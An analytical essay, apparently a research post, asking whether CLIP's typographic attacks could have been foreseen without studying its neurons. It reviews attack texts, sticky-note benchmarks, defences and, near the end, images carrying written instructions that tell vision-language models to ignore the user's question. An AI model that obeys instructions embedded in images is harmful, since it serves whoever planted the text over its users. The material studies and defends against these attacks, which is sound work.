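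The published results can't show which method is the better guide to attacks. Both lists contain only texts that worked, and the study doesn't report how many the researchers tried. Suppose they had tried four texts from the neurons and kept three, while the search went through 300 names and kept six. The neurons would then have been a far better guide. If they had instead tried 100 texts from the neurons and stopped the search as soon as it had found six good names, the opposite would be true. (All of these numbers are invented, and the published lists would look the same in both cases.)

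Some target classes are also easier to reach than others. A class may start out close to many kinds of picture, or its rivals may be weak. "Trash" may have done better than "$$$" because waste container is an easier target than piggy bank, rather than because the researchers understood its neuron better. Knowing how often the written words "piggy bank" produce that class would help, but neither list includes them.

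The rates also depend on ImageNet's classes, which include several kinds of cat and several kinds of shark. If "meow" makes CLIP label a picture as another kind of cat, the attack has worked in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't count towards the 46.5% for Siamese cat. The same goes for "shark", which applies equally to great whites and tiger sharks. These two rates probably understate how well CLIP connects the word with the animal.

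The search runs the attack and keeps what works, so it isn't a forecast from behaviour alone. Whoever set it up must already have suspected that a class name could work as an attack text, and that suspicion could have come from the neurons, the captions or tests of CLIP's ability to recognise written words.

### Whether anyone could have guessed "trash"

All three texts from the neurons are obvious associations. Ask a few people for a word that goes with a waste container and one of them will say "trash". WordNet, the source of ImageNet's classes, even lists "trash can" as a name for one. Cats meow, and dollar signs mean money, which people keep in piggy banks. A forecaster who expected CLIP to learn from captions would also have expected it to learn these connections, since the words and the things appear together all over the web. On this view, the researchers could have learned as much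 from a short game of word association as they did from the neurons.

Defenders of the neuron study can reply that word association produces far too many candidates. People also connect piggy banks with "save", "coins", "pink" and "oink", and word association doesn't show which of these CLIP uses, or how strongly. A neuron's top words narrow the list to associations that are in the model. This is a real advantage, and it would count for more if the study had shown that the neurons predict which words work best. The study gives no activations or weights alongside the success rates, so readers can't check whether a ranking based on the neurons would have put "trash" far ahead of "meow" and "$$$".

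The Siamese cat target is a good test of this reply. "Meow" suggests cats in general, so word association gives no reason to choose the Siamese over the tabby. If the researchers chose the Siamese from a neuron's weights before trying the attack, they learned something a guesser would have missed. But they may have written "meow" on some pictures, seen "Siamese cat" come up most often and made that the target. The study doesn't report which happened.

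Examining the neurons is more useful when their associations are strange. The waste-container neuron that led to "trash" also responds to necklaces. Few people would connect the two, but if the neuron works as described, writing "trash" on a picture might also raise the score for necklaces. Goh and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another that responds to actors and velociraptors, and a third that responds to angels and Los Angeles. They call such neurons "conjoined" and suspect that a superficial resemblance, such as a shared string of letters, links their subjects, though they haven't ruled out coincidence. An attack text taken from one of these neurons would have been much harder to guess than "trash", but the three attack texts that the study reports are all easy to guess.

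The study's findings on other languages also help predict which labels should fail. A neuron for positive sentiment responds to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias" as well as to "Thank You", and even to the Indonesian "Selamat". But the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It does recognise many such scripts, which activate the neurons for the matching regions. A label in Japanese should therefore push CLIP towards things connected with Japan, whatever the label means. Someone who knew that OpenAI had filtered the captions to be English could have predicted that a Japanese label would not make CLIP mistake an object for the thing named, but would have been less likely to predict the pull towards Japan.

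A forecaster could also look for such associations by comparing CLIP's output vectors for plain pictures of several thousand common words with its vectors for the captions of all the ImageNet classes. When Goh and colleagues compared word images by their internal activations, they first had to subtract the average over 10,000 of them. Without this step, two words can have a similarity of 0.98 just because both are black text on white. With a similar correction, the comparison would probably show that "trash" lies close to waste containers, and it would also show whether "trash" lies close to necklaces.

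For predicting which texts work, this comparison may even be better than reading neurons one at a time, because the output vector combines the effects of all of them. But it can't explain a strange result. If it showed that adding the word "trash" moves a picture's output vector towards necklaces, the forecaster wouldn't know why, while someone who had looked at the neuron would know that it responds to both. Someone also has to think of testing words in pictures before making the comparison, whereas the researchers who studied the neurons kept coming across words in their results.

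### Whether the attack needs multimodal neurons

Goh and colleagues make a stronger claim about the neurons when they compare typographic attacks with earlier adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a sticker with a computed pattern that makes a classifier give a chosen answer, such as "toaster". They write that typographic attacks are weaker than patches because they "only work for models with multimodal neurons". They also see an advantage, which is that anyone who knows about the weakness, including "six year olds", can exploit it with a pen and no access to the model. In OpenAI's post, the researchers are more cautious and say only that they believe this kind of attack has not appeared in earlier systems.

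If the stronger claim is right, the attack works only on models that have such neurons, and one could check a new model for the weakness by looking for them. The study offers some support for this. Its comparison neuron from an older classifier shows no significant response to text, and the researchers found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, whatever its size.

Showing that multimodal neurons are necessary for typographic attacks would require testing whether written labels mislead a model that reads well but has no such neurons. The study reports no such test. In the models it examined, multimodal neurons occurred together with training on captions and an ability to read, so the observations would also fit the claim that the attacks work only on models that learned to read from captions. A forecaster could have made that claim without looking at any neurons.

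A typographic attack may also work without a neuron for its subject. OpenAI's post reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, yet the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They believe the information is spread across the activations, perhaps as a direction that no single neuron represents. Most of the people CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own and are represented by combinations of neurons. Such a combination could let the written name of a city or person move a picture towards the class it names.

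If the claim also covers combinations of neurons, it requires only that the written word and the thing it names share some internal feature. That is almost certainly true, but the attack's success on linear probes already implies it, so the wider claim is little extra reason to credit the study of single neurons.

Results on Vision Transformers make the narrow version harder to defend. Goh and colleagues' neurons come from a convolutional layer, which standard Vision Transformers don't have, yet written class names still cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by more than half. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) traces the effect in transformer models to certain attention heads that carry information about written text. It reports that a defence requiring no retraining improves performance by up to 19.6% on a typographic version of ImageNet-100. These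 models may also contain multimodal neurons, but the defence acts on the attention heads.

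## What was noticed first, and by whom

The best evidence of how OpenAI's researchers came to try the attack is the list of author contributions at the end of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to the list, Alec Radford developed CLIP and "first observed that CLIP was learning to read". He also gave weekly advice to Gabriel Goh, who led the neuron study. "Upon the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images", Radford proposed typographic attacks as a promising research direction. Chelsea Voss then investigated them and confirmed that they were real.

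If the list is accurate, the attack began as a prediction. Radford thought it was promising before Voss showed that it worked, although the list doesn't record how confident Radford was. It is less clear what he based the prediction on.

The team knew that CLIP could read. In the January paper on CLIP, Radford and colleagues write that they noticed primitive OCR early in the model's development. Radford, who proposed the attack, and Goh, who led the neuron study, both worked on that paper. This limits what the episode can show about neuron interpretation, because we can't observe what the team would have thought of from the neurons alone.

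### Two readings of one sentence

The main uncertainty is how "the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images" was made. It may have come from watching CLIP's behaviour, if somebody noticed, for example, that CLIP recognised a shop only when its sign was in view. Or it may have come from the neuron work, if Goh or a colleague found that a unit that counts in favour of a class also fires for the class's written name.

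The wording slightly suggests that the behaviour was noticed first. It describes what CLIP does with images and doesn't mention neurons, which come up often elsewhere in the list. The same list credits Goh with discovering multimodal neurons, and Goh and Michael Petrov with finding the Spider-Man neuron, so it could easily have included that Radford made his proposal after the team found neurons that respond to text. The team also tested CLIP informally while studying its neurons. OpenAI reports that they noticed CLIP's knowledge of San Francisco by running their own photographs through the model, and that they never found a neuron for it.

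The context suggests that the discovery came from studying the neurons. The sentence about it directly follows the one about Radford's weekly advice to Goh, and a "promising research direction" sounds like part of that advice. Radford already knew that CLIP could read, but the discovery that it used text to classify images must have been a separate finding, since a model could read the sign above a bakery and still recognise the bakery by its bread. The study's sparse linear probe could have revealed this use of text, because it shows which neurons contribute to which classes.

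But a simple behavioural test could also have led to the discovery, or it may have come from both testing CLIP's behaviour and examining its neurons. If some of the top images for a neuron show only a word, a person looking through them learns about the neuron and sees how CLIP responds to writing at the same time. There is too little published evidence to choose confidently between these possibilities.

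The list credits Voss with next proposing and finding attacks "in-the-wild", which probably means physical ones like the labelled apple. She investigated how the neurons respond to images of dictionary words only after finishing this part of the project. So at least some of the study's most systematic evidence about neurons and words came after the attacks had worked. The team picked "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking through the neurons, so they must have had other evidence by then, but the top images for each neuron could have been enough.

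Goh and colleagues present the attack as an idea they had because the neurons react so strongly to text. A reader could easily assume that the lists of words for each neuron were among their reasons for trying it. Voss's entry suggests that the article doesn't follow the order of events exactly, though some neurons may still have prompted the idea.

If researchers discovered the attack from CLIP's behaviour, then they actually took the route that critics later proposed. Studying the neurons would then have contributed some of the attack texts and part of the explanation. If the discovery came from studying the neurons, that work gave the idea to somebody who already knew that CLIP could read. That would be a real success for neuron interpretation, but it wouldn't show that a person without access to the neurons would have missed the attack.

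### What the researchers told the public

OpenAI's 4 March post follows the same order as the article, describing the neurons first and then the attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* attributes the weakness to CLIP's high level of abstraction. Both explain why the attack works but not how the researchers thought of it.

Kahn (2021) interviewed Goh and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for the Fortune article *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*. Kahn writes that, according to the researchers, "their methods had uncovered" CLIP's tendency to follow a written word or symbol. This is the closest thing to a public claim that interpretation came first. But it is Kahn's paraphrase, and "methods" could include showing the model pictures of words. The remark would also be true if Radford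 had suggested the attack because of CLIP's behaviour and the others had then used the neurons to develop it.

Sutskever told Kahn that neural networks might have "hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing". That is a reasonable argument for looking inside them. The typographic attack is a poor example, though, because anyone can find it by testing CLIP with a pen and a piece of paper, and only the idea for that test was missing.

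The journal Distill published the study and lists three anonymous reviews of it. Reviewers usually judge a finished draft, so they would know how the idea arose only if the authors had told them. Notes or messages from the time of Radford's proposal would be much better evidence.

### Eight weeks in which anyone could have said it

OpenAI released CLIP on 5 January 2021 and published the neuron study on 4 March. Anyone could have publicly predicted the attack during those eight weeks, and the main premise, that CLIP could read text in images, was easy to find. VentureBeat's report on the launch listed OCR among CLIP's abilities. On 18 January, someone who had built a search tool with CLIP posted that a result for "stock photography" was a nice example of the model's reading.

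No public forecast from those weeks is known. The nearest thing to an early discovery comes from Paint.wtf, an online drawing game that Roboflow, a computer vision company, built with a partner in a weekend shortly after OpenAI released CLIP. The game asked players to draw silly things, such as a shark in a barrel, and used CLIP to rank the results. Hayden's *Notebook* (2021) described it in an Iowa business newspaper on 4 February. In a talk published later by AI Engineer, a series of technical conferences, the game's makers said it had 120,000 players in its first week and discussed how to stop players from using handwritten text to raise their scores.

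It isn't clear when players started writing the name of a thing instead of drawing it. They had a good reason to try it early, because writing "raccoon" is easier than drawing one. If they did so in February 2021, people with no interest in neurons had found by trial and error that a handwritten name worked on CLIP in place of a picture.

This trick is a little easier than fooling a classifier, where the written word has to beat the real object. The game compares many drawings with a single prompt $t$, and a drawing $x$ ranks above a drawing $y$ when

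$$\cos\big(f(x), g(t)\big) > \cos\big(f(y), g(t)\big)$$

The player only has to make one drawing match the caption better than the other drawings do, and many of those may be bad. So the trick would show that handwriting raises an image's similarity to the caption it names, but not that a label can make CLIP misclassify an apple. It would still have been useful to a forecaster, since OpenAI's tests had left some doubt about whether CLIP could read handwriting at all.

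Players were discussing the game before the neuron study came out. In *Artist's Statement*, a MetaFilter forum thread from 8 February 2021, one player boasted of coming fifth out of forty, and another wondered why the game had marked a drawing of a shark as unsafe for work. These comments show curiosity about how the program judged pictures, but they are not predictions about written labels.

Artists might also have noticed. *Alien Dreams*, a history of art made with CLIP, describes how people used the model to steer image generators. One of these, The Big Sleep, appeared within weeks of the first experiments. Such a program repeatedly changes an image to raise CLIP's score for a chosen caption. If written words raise the score, the program may draw them, and later programs of this kind did sometimes write parts of the caption into the picture. Because the program keeps only changes that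 raise the score, someone who saw this and thought about the cause would have been very close to the attack. No one appears to have drawn this conclusion in public before 4 March.

The lack of a forecast is only weak evidence that the attack was hard to foresee. Even if it was easy to foresee, there might have been only a 30% chance that somebody would publish the prediction within eight weeks, and a 50% chance that the post would still be findable now. (Both numbers are invented.) We would then expect to find no forecast 85% of the time. If the attack was impossible to foresee, we would never find one. Finding none therefore favours "impossible" over "easy" by a factor of only about 1.2. Many people who could have made the prediction also had no reason to publish it, and outsiders couldn't test RN50x4, the model that the neuron study focused on, until OpenAI released its weights on 4 March.

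A forecast from January 2021 would be more informative, since it would show that at least one person could predict the attack without looking at CLIP's neurons. But thousands of people were trying out CLIP, and some were bound to guess right. To learn how predictable the attack was, we would also need to know how many people guessed wrong, and whether the forecaster named this attack or only warned that CLIP could be fooled somehow.

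### What outsiders found once they knew

Before Fort wrote that the effect was predictable in retrospect, he had published another post about fooling CLIP by making tiny changes to an image's pixels. So he knew the model well and was already looking for its weaknesses, but he wrote about labels only after OpenAI had. This is some evidence that the attack was easier to recognise than to think of, though he is only one person and had been concentrating on pixels.

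The discovery would also have taken little effort. He estimated that others could repeat the results of his experiment with handwritten labels in under five minutes on a free GPU. Someone predicting from CLIP's behaviour alone could have run the version with correct labels without running the attack itself, because no label contradicted its picture. Adding those labels corrected every wrong answer CLIP had given, so the step from there to misleading labels would have been fairly obvious.

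Fort also found that CLIP could often still read the word on a label after he changed only the pixels inside the label to push the model towards a third class. The same amount of change spread over the whole image fooled it easily. He suggests that the label's small area may explain the difference.

On 18 March, Noever and Noever (2021) described a much wider range of attacks in *Reading Isn't Believing*. They call these attacks "white-box" because CLIP's design and weights were public, but their tests used only images and the model's outputs, which makes them black-box tests by the usual definition. For comparison, they gave the same images to ResNeXt, an ordinary image classifier.

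Their examples give some idea of when a label changes CLIP's answer. CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple with "bee" written on it as a bee with more than 98% confidence, and writing "beetle" also produced "bee". On a picture of a Model T Ford, a small "bike" lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but a larger "mountain bike" or "oxcart" did change it. "Meat loaf" worked on an empty crossword puzzle, but it had to be much bigger when other words filled the background. In another test, black letters worked and red ones failed. The researchers chose these single examples, so we can't infer from them how often each kind of attack works. But they do show that one can study the size of the effect without looking at any neurons.

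Noever and Noever summarised CLIP's behaviour as a tendency to "read first, look later". They introduce the phrase with "like previous authors", so readers could credit it to Goh and colleagues, but it doesn't appear in Goh and colleagues' neuron study. The Noevers knew from the start that the attack worked and cite the neuron study for it, so their paper isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

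### Why "predictable in retrospect" is weak testimony

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in 1975. He gave participants a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing more, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the outcomes had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the account.

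Participants who had read that the British won gave that outcome a probability of more than half on average, compared with about a third among those who had read no outcome. The other outcomes also seemed more likely to people who believed they had happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

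Relying on people's memories of their predictions doesn't solve the problem. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Fort's remark has this weakness, and there is no earlier estimate to compare it with. He may be right that the attack was predictable, but he would probably have thought so even if its success had been hard to predict beforehand.

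Hindsight also affects more careful arguments, even if they use only evidence from before March 2021. VentureBeat's report listed OCR along with recognising places and actions. Someone could have predicted from the last two that a poster of the Eiffel Tower would make CLIP misname the apple in front of it, or that a person miming a tennis serve would make it see a racket. Someone who already knows which attack became famous will pick OCR from the list and ignore the rest. A fairer test would be to give the January paper to people who had never heard of the attack and ask them to rate a dozen possible attacks, including some that fail.

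The neurons also look more predictive in hindsight. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's abstract features may "seem natural in retrospect". Once we know that dollar signs can make CLIP classify a poodle as a piggy bank, the finance neuron looks like a clear warning, but the team was looking at thousands of neurons, and most of them suggested no particular attack.

Radford's proposal is the one known prediction that doesn't have this problem, since he made it before Voss had confirmed the attack. His reasons are harder to recover, because he would now be recalling them with knowledge of the result, like the students who tried to remember what they had expected of Nixon's trip.

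## Whether a model that can read must be misled by text

The behaviour-only argument is weakest where it infers from CLIP's ability to read that a written word will outweigh the rest of the picture. This doesn't follow, because people read labels without mistaking the objects that carry them. Someone who finds an apple labelled "iPod" reads the word and still sees an apple.

### What the wrong word does to people

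In 1935 the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop asked students to name the ink colours of a hundred colour words printed in mismatched ink, such as "red" in green. They took about 110 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds for a hundred coloured squares. When they read the words aloud, the mismatched ink hardly slowed them down. The slowdown in naming colours, now called the Stroop effect, shows that people can't completely ignore a word even when they try. But they mostly still name the right colour, so a word can influence people without deciding their answer.

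*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a similar test of CLIP. Goh and colleagues gave the model colour words in mismatched colours and used zero-shot classification to identify the colour. They report a "very high error rate" without giving a figure. They explain this by saying that CLIP, unlike people, can't slow down for a harder task.

Another difference seems at least as important: Stroop's students knew that they had to name the ink, but CLIP's image encoder never receives the question. It produces the same vector for a picture whether the user wants to know the colour, the spelling or the object. The user can specify the task only through the captions. A forecaster could have learned this from CLIP's published design, and it is a good reason to doubt that CLIP would handle labels as people do.

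The colour test is also harder for CLIP than the labelled apple, because a coloured word has no shape or texture to compete with the writing. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) ran a much more thorough Stroop test and again found that text strongly affects how CLIP labels colours. It also found many CLIP neurons that respond selectively to text, especially in the deepest layers, and fewer that respond to a colour in several forms. If CLIP is weak at recognising colour, a word can easily override that recognition, so we can't infer that a word would also override its recognition of an apple.

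### How much weight the text needs

A small calculation separates reading from being misled. Let $o$ be CLIP's vector for the bare apple and $r$ its vector for a plain picture of the word "iPod", both scaled to length one. Suppose that the vector for the labelled apple is a weighted sum of the two:

$$v = (1-w)\,o + w\,r$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the text, between 0 and 1. The real network is not this simple, and a label also hides part of the apple, but the sum is accurate enough for this argument. The cosines below are invented, and those for the bare apple are the same as in the first section's example.

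| | Caption for apple | Caption for iPod |
|---|---|---|
| Bare apple, $o$ | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| The word "iPod" alone, $r$ | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Each class's score for the labelled apple is then a weighted average of its two cosines:

$$\text{apple: } 0.27(1-w) + 0.21w = 0.27 - 0.06w$$

$$\text{iPod: } 0.24(1-w) + 0.30w = 0.24 + 0.06w$$

CLIP also divides both scores by the length of $v$, but the calculation leaves this out because it can't change which score is higher. The scores are equal when $0.03 = 0.12w$, so the answer changes from apple to iPod at $w = 0.25$. With a multiplier of 100 and only these two classes, the probabilities are as follows.

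| Text weight $w$ | Apple score | iPod score | Probability of "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.270 | 0.240 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.246 | 0.264 | 86% |
| 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.270 | 95% |

More generally, if the bare apple favours the right class by $m$ and the word alone favours the target class by $q$, the answer changes at

$$w^{*} = \frac{m}{m+q}$$

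IIIT5K's images are cropped words, so they test CLIP when $w$ is close to 1. High scores on them show that $q$ is positive for most words, but they don't show how large $w$ is when an apple fills most of the picture.

If CLIP can read the label on the apple, $w$ must be above zero, but it could be very small. At $w = 0.1$, a linear probe might still recover the word, because the labelled apple's vector differs from the bare apple's in a consistent direction. CLIP would answer "apple" with 86% probability, so it would read labels without being misled by them, much as people do.

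The formula makes predictions that a forecaster could check. An object that CLIP recognises easily has a large $m$, so it should be harder to attack. If $m$ were 0.06, the text would need a weight of 0.4 for the attack to succeed, and if $m$ were 0.01, a weight of 0.1 would be enough. An attack should also work better when the word names a class that the picture already resembles, because $m$ is then small.

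Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, found both patterns. They wrote each of 579 one-word class names on 30,940 ImageNet pictures that an open version of CLIP had classified correctly. The attacks succeeded less often when the model had given the right class a high probability beforehand, and more often when the clean picture's vector was close to the attack text's vector. In a further test, they gave every picture a different word. Choosing the words by similarity improved the success rate by 21% over choosing at random, counting any wrong answer as a success.

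That is a useful forecast of which attacks will work, and it requires only CLIP's output vectors. But many words were weak in the same experiment, and success varied greatly from word to word. Wang and colleagues classed a word as highly effective if it moved more than 20% of the pictures to its own class. The neuron study's higher rates are for a different model and for texts that had already worked.

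### The caption that isn't on the list

Soon after OpenAI published the attack, some people objected that it exaggerated CLIP's error. CLIP may correctly represent the picture as an apple with a note that reads "iPod", but the user has given it only single class names to choose from. None describes the whole picture, and "iPod" describes part of it. Others showed informally that better captions made such mistakes much less common.

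In the numerical example, suppose the user adds the caption "an apple with a label that says iPod". The caption's vector might have a cosine of 0.265 with the bare apple and 0.285 with the word alone. At a text weight of 0.4, the caption scores 0.273, which beats iPod at 0.264 and apple at 0.246. Adding the caption changes the list of answers but not the picture's vector.

But the longer caption might score higher only because it contains both words. A stricter test would also include the caption "an iPod with a label that says apple". If CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score of these two, it would have distinguished the word for the object from the word on the label. Writing such captions also requires knowing what the label says, and the user of a classifier normally doesn't know that.

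Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, measured how much making the same change to every caption can help. They inserted an artificial word before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog", and left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. The word is a single vector, which they tuned on ImageNet pictures with wrong labels written on them. The tuning rewarded correct answers on these pictures and penalised any change in CLIP's answers on the clean ones.

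On photographs of objects with real labels, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, so the new captions removed a third of the errors. On ordinary pictures, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The image vectors did not change, so they must already have contained enough information about the objects to correct those errors. Part of the failure therefore lies in the choice of captions, though more than a third of the labelled objects were still misclassified. However, no user would have typed this prefix, since it isn't an English word and the researchers needed examples of the attack to find it.

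This objection weakens the claim that CLIP can't tell an apple from an iPod, but it hardly weakens the prediction that a label would change CLIP's answer, because that prediction was about ordinary zero-shot classification. Someone who noticed that the class list didn't include "an apple with a label" had one more reason to expect the attack to work.

### Taking the reading out of the image vector

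In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022), Joanna Materzyńska, Antonio Torralba and David Bau tried to separate CLIP's reading from its recognition of objects. They found that CLIP matches pictures of words with photographs of the scenes the words describe, which suggests that it mixes a word's spelling with its meaning. But CLIP was also good at matching nonsense words, which have a spelling and no meaning. They then trained a linear transformation of CLIP's output that either isolates spelling or removes it, and concluded that they could separate spelling cleanly from the processing of natural images.

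Azuma and Matsui later compared this transformation with their own prefix and with PAINT, a method by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022). PAINT retrains the image encoder on attacked pictures, then averages the new weights with the old ones. All the versions they compared start from the same ViT-B/32 model.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Text added digitally | Photographs of real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
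| Unchanged CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Transformation that removes spelling | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Learned prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. The first two columns are averages over ten sets of pictures and the last is an average over three, with different lists of classes, so we can compare methods within a column but not across columns.

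Removing the spelling raised accuracy on real labels by 17 points, which is strong evidence that reading and recognition occupy partly different directions in CLIP's output. The separation looks less complete here than in the original paper, because accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 12 points. Azuma and Matsui tested the transformation as a rival to their own method, and it might do better with other settings. Even so, their table shows that one can make CLIP much harder to mislead while keeping most of its ability to recognise things.

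Whether the model can still read afterwards depends on the method. The prefix doesn't change the image vectors, so anyone using ordinary captions can still read words from them. But when *Dyslexify* (2025) suppressed the attention heads that carry text, accuracy on IIIT5K fell by 8 to 30 points.

In another experiment from psychology, people are slower to name a picture when a wrong word is printed on it, and the delay depends on how the word's meaning relates to the picture. In *Language-Biased Image Classification* (2022), Yoann Lemesle and colleagues put words on pictures to test whether CLIP behaves similarly. The words distorted CLIP's answers for both broad and narrower categories, but the effect did not depend on how the word's meaning related to the picture. Lemesle and colleagues concluded that CLIP's image side does not share a representation of meaning between written words and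 pictures, although the words dominate its answers.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the multimodal-neuron explanation, but it is probably too strong. If CLIP linked writing only to its exact spelling in a caption, writing "$$$" shouldn't produce "piggy bank", and the attacks shouldn't work on linear probes, which involve no captions. Wang and colleagues' finding about similarity doesn't directly contradict the conclusion, because two things can be close in CLIP's vector space without being related in meaning.

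### Ninety-nine models and a sticky note

If reading were enough to make a model vulnerable, models that read equally well should be about equally easy to fool. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest comparison. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, producing 1,162 pictures with 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. The researchers also made two edited versions of each picture: a clean one, with the writing covered in the colour of the note, and one with the handwriting replaced by a printed font.

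In one test, 99 models of CLIP's general type had to choose between two answers, the object and the attack word. Handwritten attack words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, the figure given in the first section, and printed ones lowered it by 36. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores well below that is usually choosing the word. RN50x4, the main subject of the neuron study, scored 98.2% on the clean pictures and 32.9% on those with handwriting. OpenAI's models did unusually badly whatever their size.

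Forecasters in 2021 had good reason to worry about handwriting, and the *SCAM* results partly justify that worry. On average, a model that did well on the clean pictures was fooled by 341 pictures in both the printed and handwritten versions, by 154 only in print and by 18 only in handwriting. Bigger notes also worked better, as we would expect if they give the text more weight.

The training data made a large difference to accuracy under attack. Versions of ViT-B/16 that all scored nearly perfectly on the clean pictures ranged from 39.7% for OpenAI's own model to 91.8% for one trained on a filtered part of CommonPool, a collection of web images and captions. The amount of training also differed, since the CommonPool model trained on about a billion samples and some of the others on many times more.

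*SCAM*'s full results include models trained on CommonPool at four scales. At each scale, one model was trained on the unfiltered image-text pairs, and another only on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had given high similarity scores.

| Training samples | Model | Unfiltered: clean | Unfiltered: attacked | CLIP-filtered: clean | CLIP-filtered: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | ViT-B/32 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
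| 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 90.7 |
| 1 billion | ViT-B/16 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 71.2 |
| 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 99.5 | 74.7 | 99.5 | 57.6 |

The notes don't fool the smaller models at all, even though these recognise many of the objects, while the larger models recognise almost every object and are much easier to fool. At the two larger scales, filtering with CLIP adds 17 or 18 points to the damage. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the model used for filtering passes on its own weakness. This fits the suspicion that CLIP prefers pairs whose picture contains words from the caption, and Cao and colleagues' finding that training on images without text almost removes the weakness.

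A model that resisted the sticky notes at 128 million samples may just have been unable to read them. But Lin and colleagues tested a weak DataComp model, probably this unfiltered one or a close relative, and found that its vectors for a pictured word and the same word as text were already fairly similar. If it is the same model, it had learned something about words before they could outweigh objects, so its text weight was above zero but below the threshold. However, the words in that test filled the picture and the sticky notes don't, so the model may still have been unable to read the notes.

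We can't tell from the table how much of the change comes from longer training, because the models also become larger and divide the image into smaller patches. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between size and vulnerability across the 99 models. Models with smaller patches generally made more errors, perhaps because smaller patches preserve finer details such as letters, although the largest model they compared on the same data was an exception.

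The training objective may matter too. SigLIP replaces CLIP's choice among many captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair. With the same training data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% under attack and CLIP models 69.0%. That comparison includes only two models of each kind.

### Models that answer questions

Many newer systems pass the features from an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. LLaVA is an open family of such systems. The versions tested in *SCAM* all use an OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% under attack on its own. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about 58%, and the version with 34 billion scored 84.9%.

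The encoder is the same in all three, so the improvement must come from what happens to its features afterwards. Unlike CLIP's zero-shot classifier, LLaVA receives the question "What entity is depicted in the image?" along with the picture. It also receives features from different parts of the image instead of one combined vector, which should make it easier to tell the note from the object. Westerhoff and colleagues built a small LLaVA with an encoder that is much harder to fool on its own, but it scored lower than the original both under attack (45.5% compared with 54.7%) and on clean pictures.

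The commercial models in the study were harder to fool. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2 and the smaller GPT-4o mini lost 14.7. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers don't publish enough about them to explain the differences. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference to any of the question-answering models.

The damage from a misread label also depends on the system around the model. *Not What You Asked For* put stickers in simulated homes, each with the name of the object a robot was looking for. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, which the researchers had selected from 1,199 because they could attribute a failure in them to the sticker. They report that the robot's normal object detector doesn't react to writing. They added CLIP to the robot and let it overrule the detector whenever a similarity score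 passed a threshold, so the result applies to robots that rely on CLIP in this way.

### Are better readers easier to fool?

A few researchers have compared models' reading ability with their vulnerability, and the results conflict. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions on pictures telling a model to ignore the user's question and do something else. Across five models, the correlation between OCR accuracy and attack success was 0.861, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.99. GPT-4V, the best reader, was also good at following instructions, and this attack requires that ability, unlike a misleading label on an apple.

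*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) found that smaller models detected written prompts well but were less vulnerable to them. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often when the embedding of a picture of text was closer to that of the original text, with a correlation between distance and success as strong as −0.93. This distance measures how legible the text is, however, and even at readable sizes, attacks succeeded 17–22% of the time against Claude and 67–75% of the time against Mistral.

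The best evidence on labels on objects comes from LLaVA. On TextVQA, a test of questions about text in pictures, the versions with about 7 billion parameters score 64% or 65%, the 13-billion version 66.9% and the 34-billion version 69.3%. The 34-billion version was also by far the least likely to be misled by labels. Three models can't establish a general rule, particularly as they use different language models, but they show that a model can read better without being misled more often.

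Comparing word-reading scores with typographic attack success across many encoders of CLIP's type would tell us the most about CLIP, but nobody appears to have published this comparison. It would be easy to run IIIT5K on the 99 models in *SCAM*. The CommonPool results suggest that reading scores and attack success would rise together at first, as models go from barely reading to reading well. Among models that already read well, differences in training data could easily matter more than differences in reading ability.

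## Later predictions drawn from CLIP's internals

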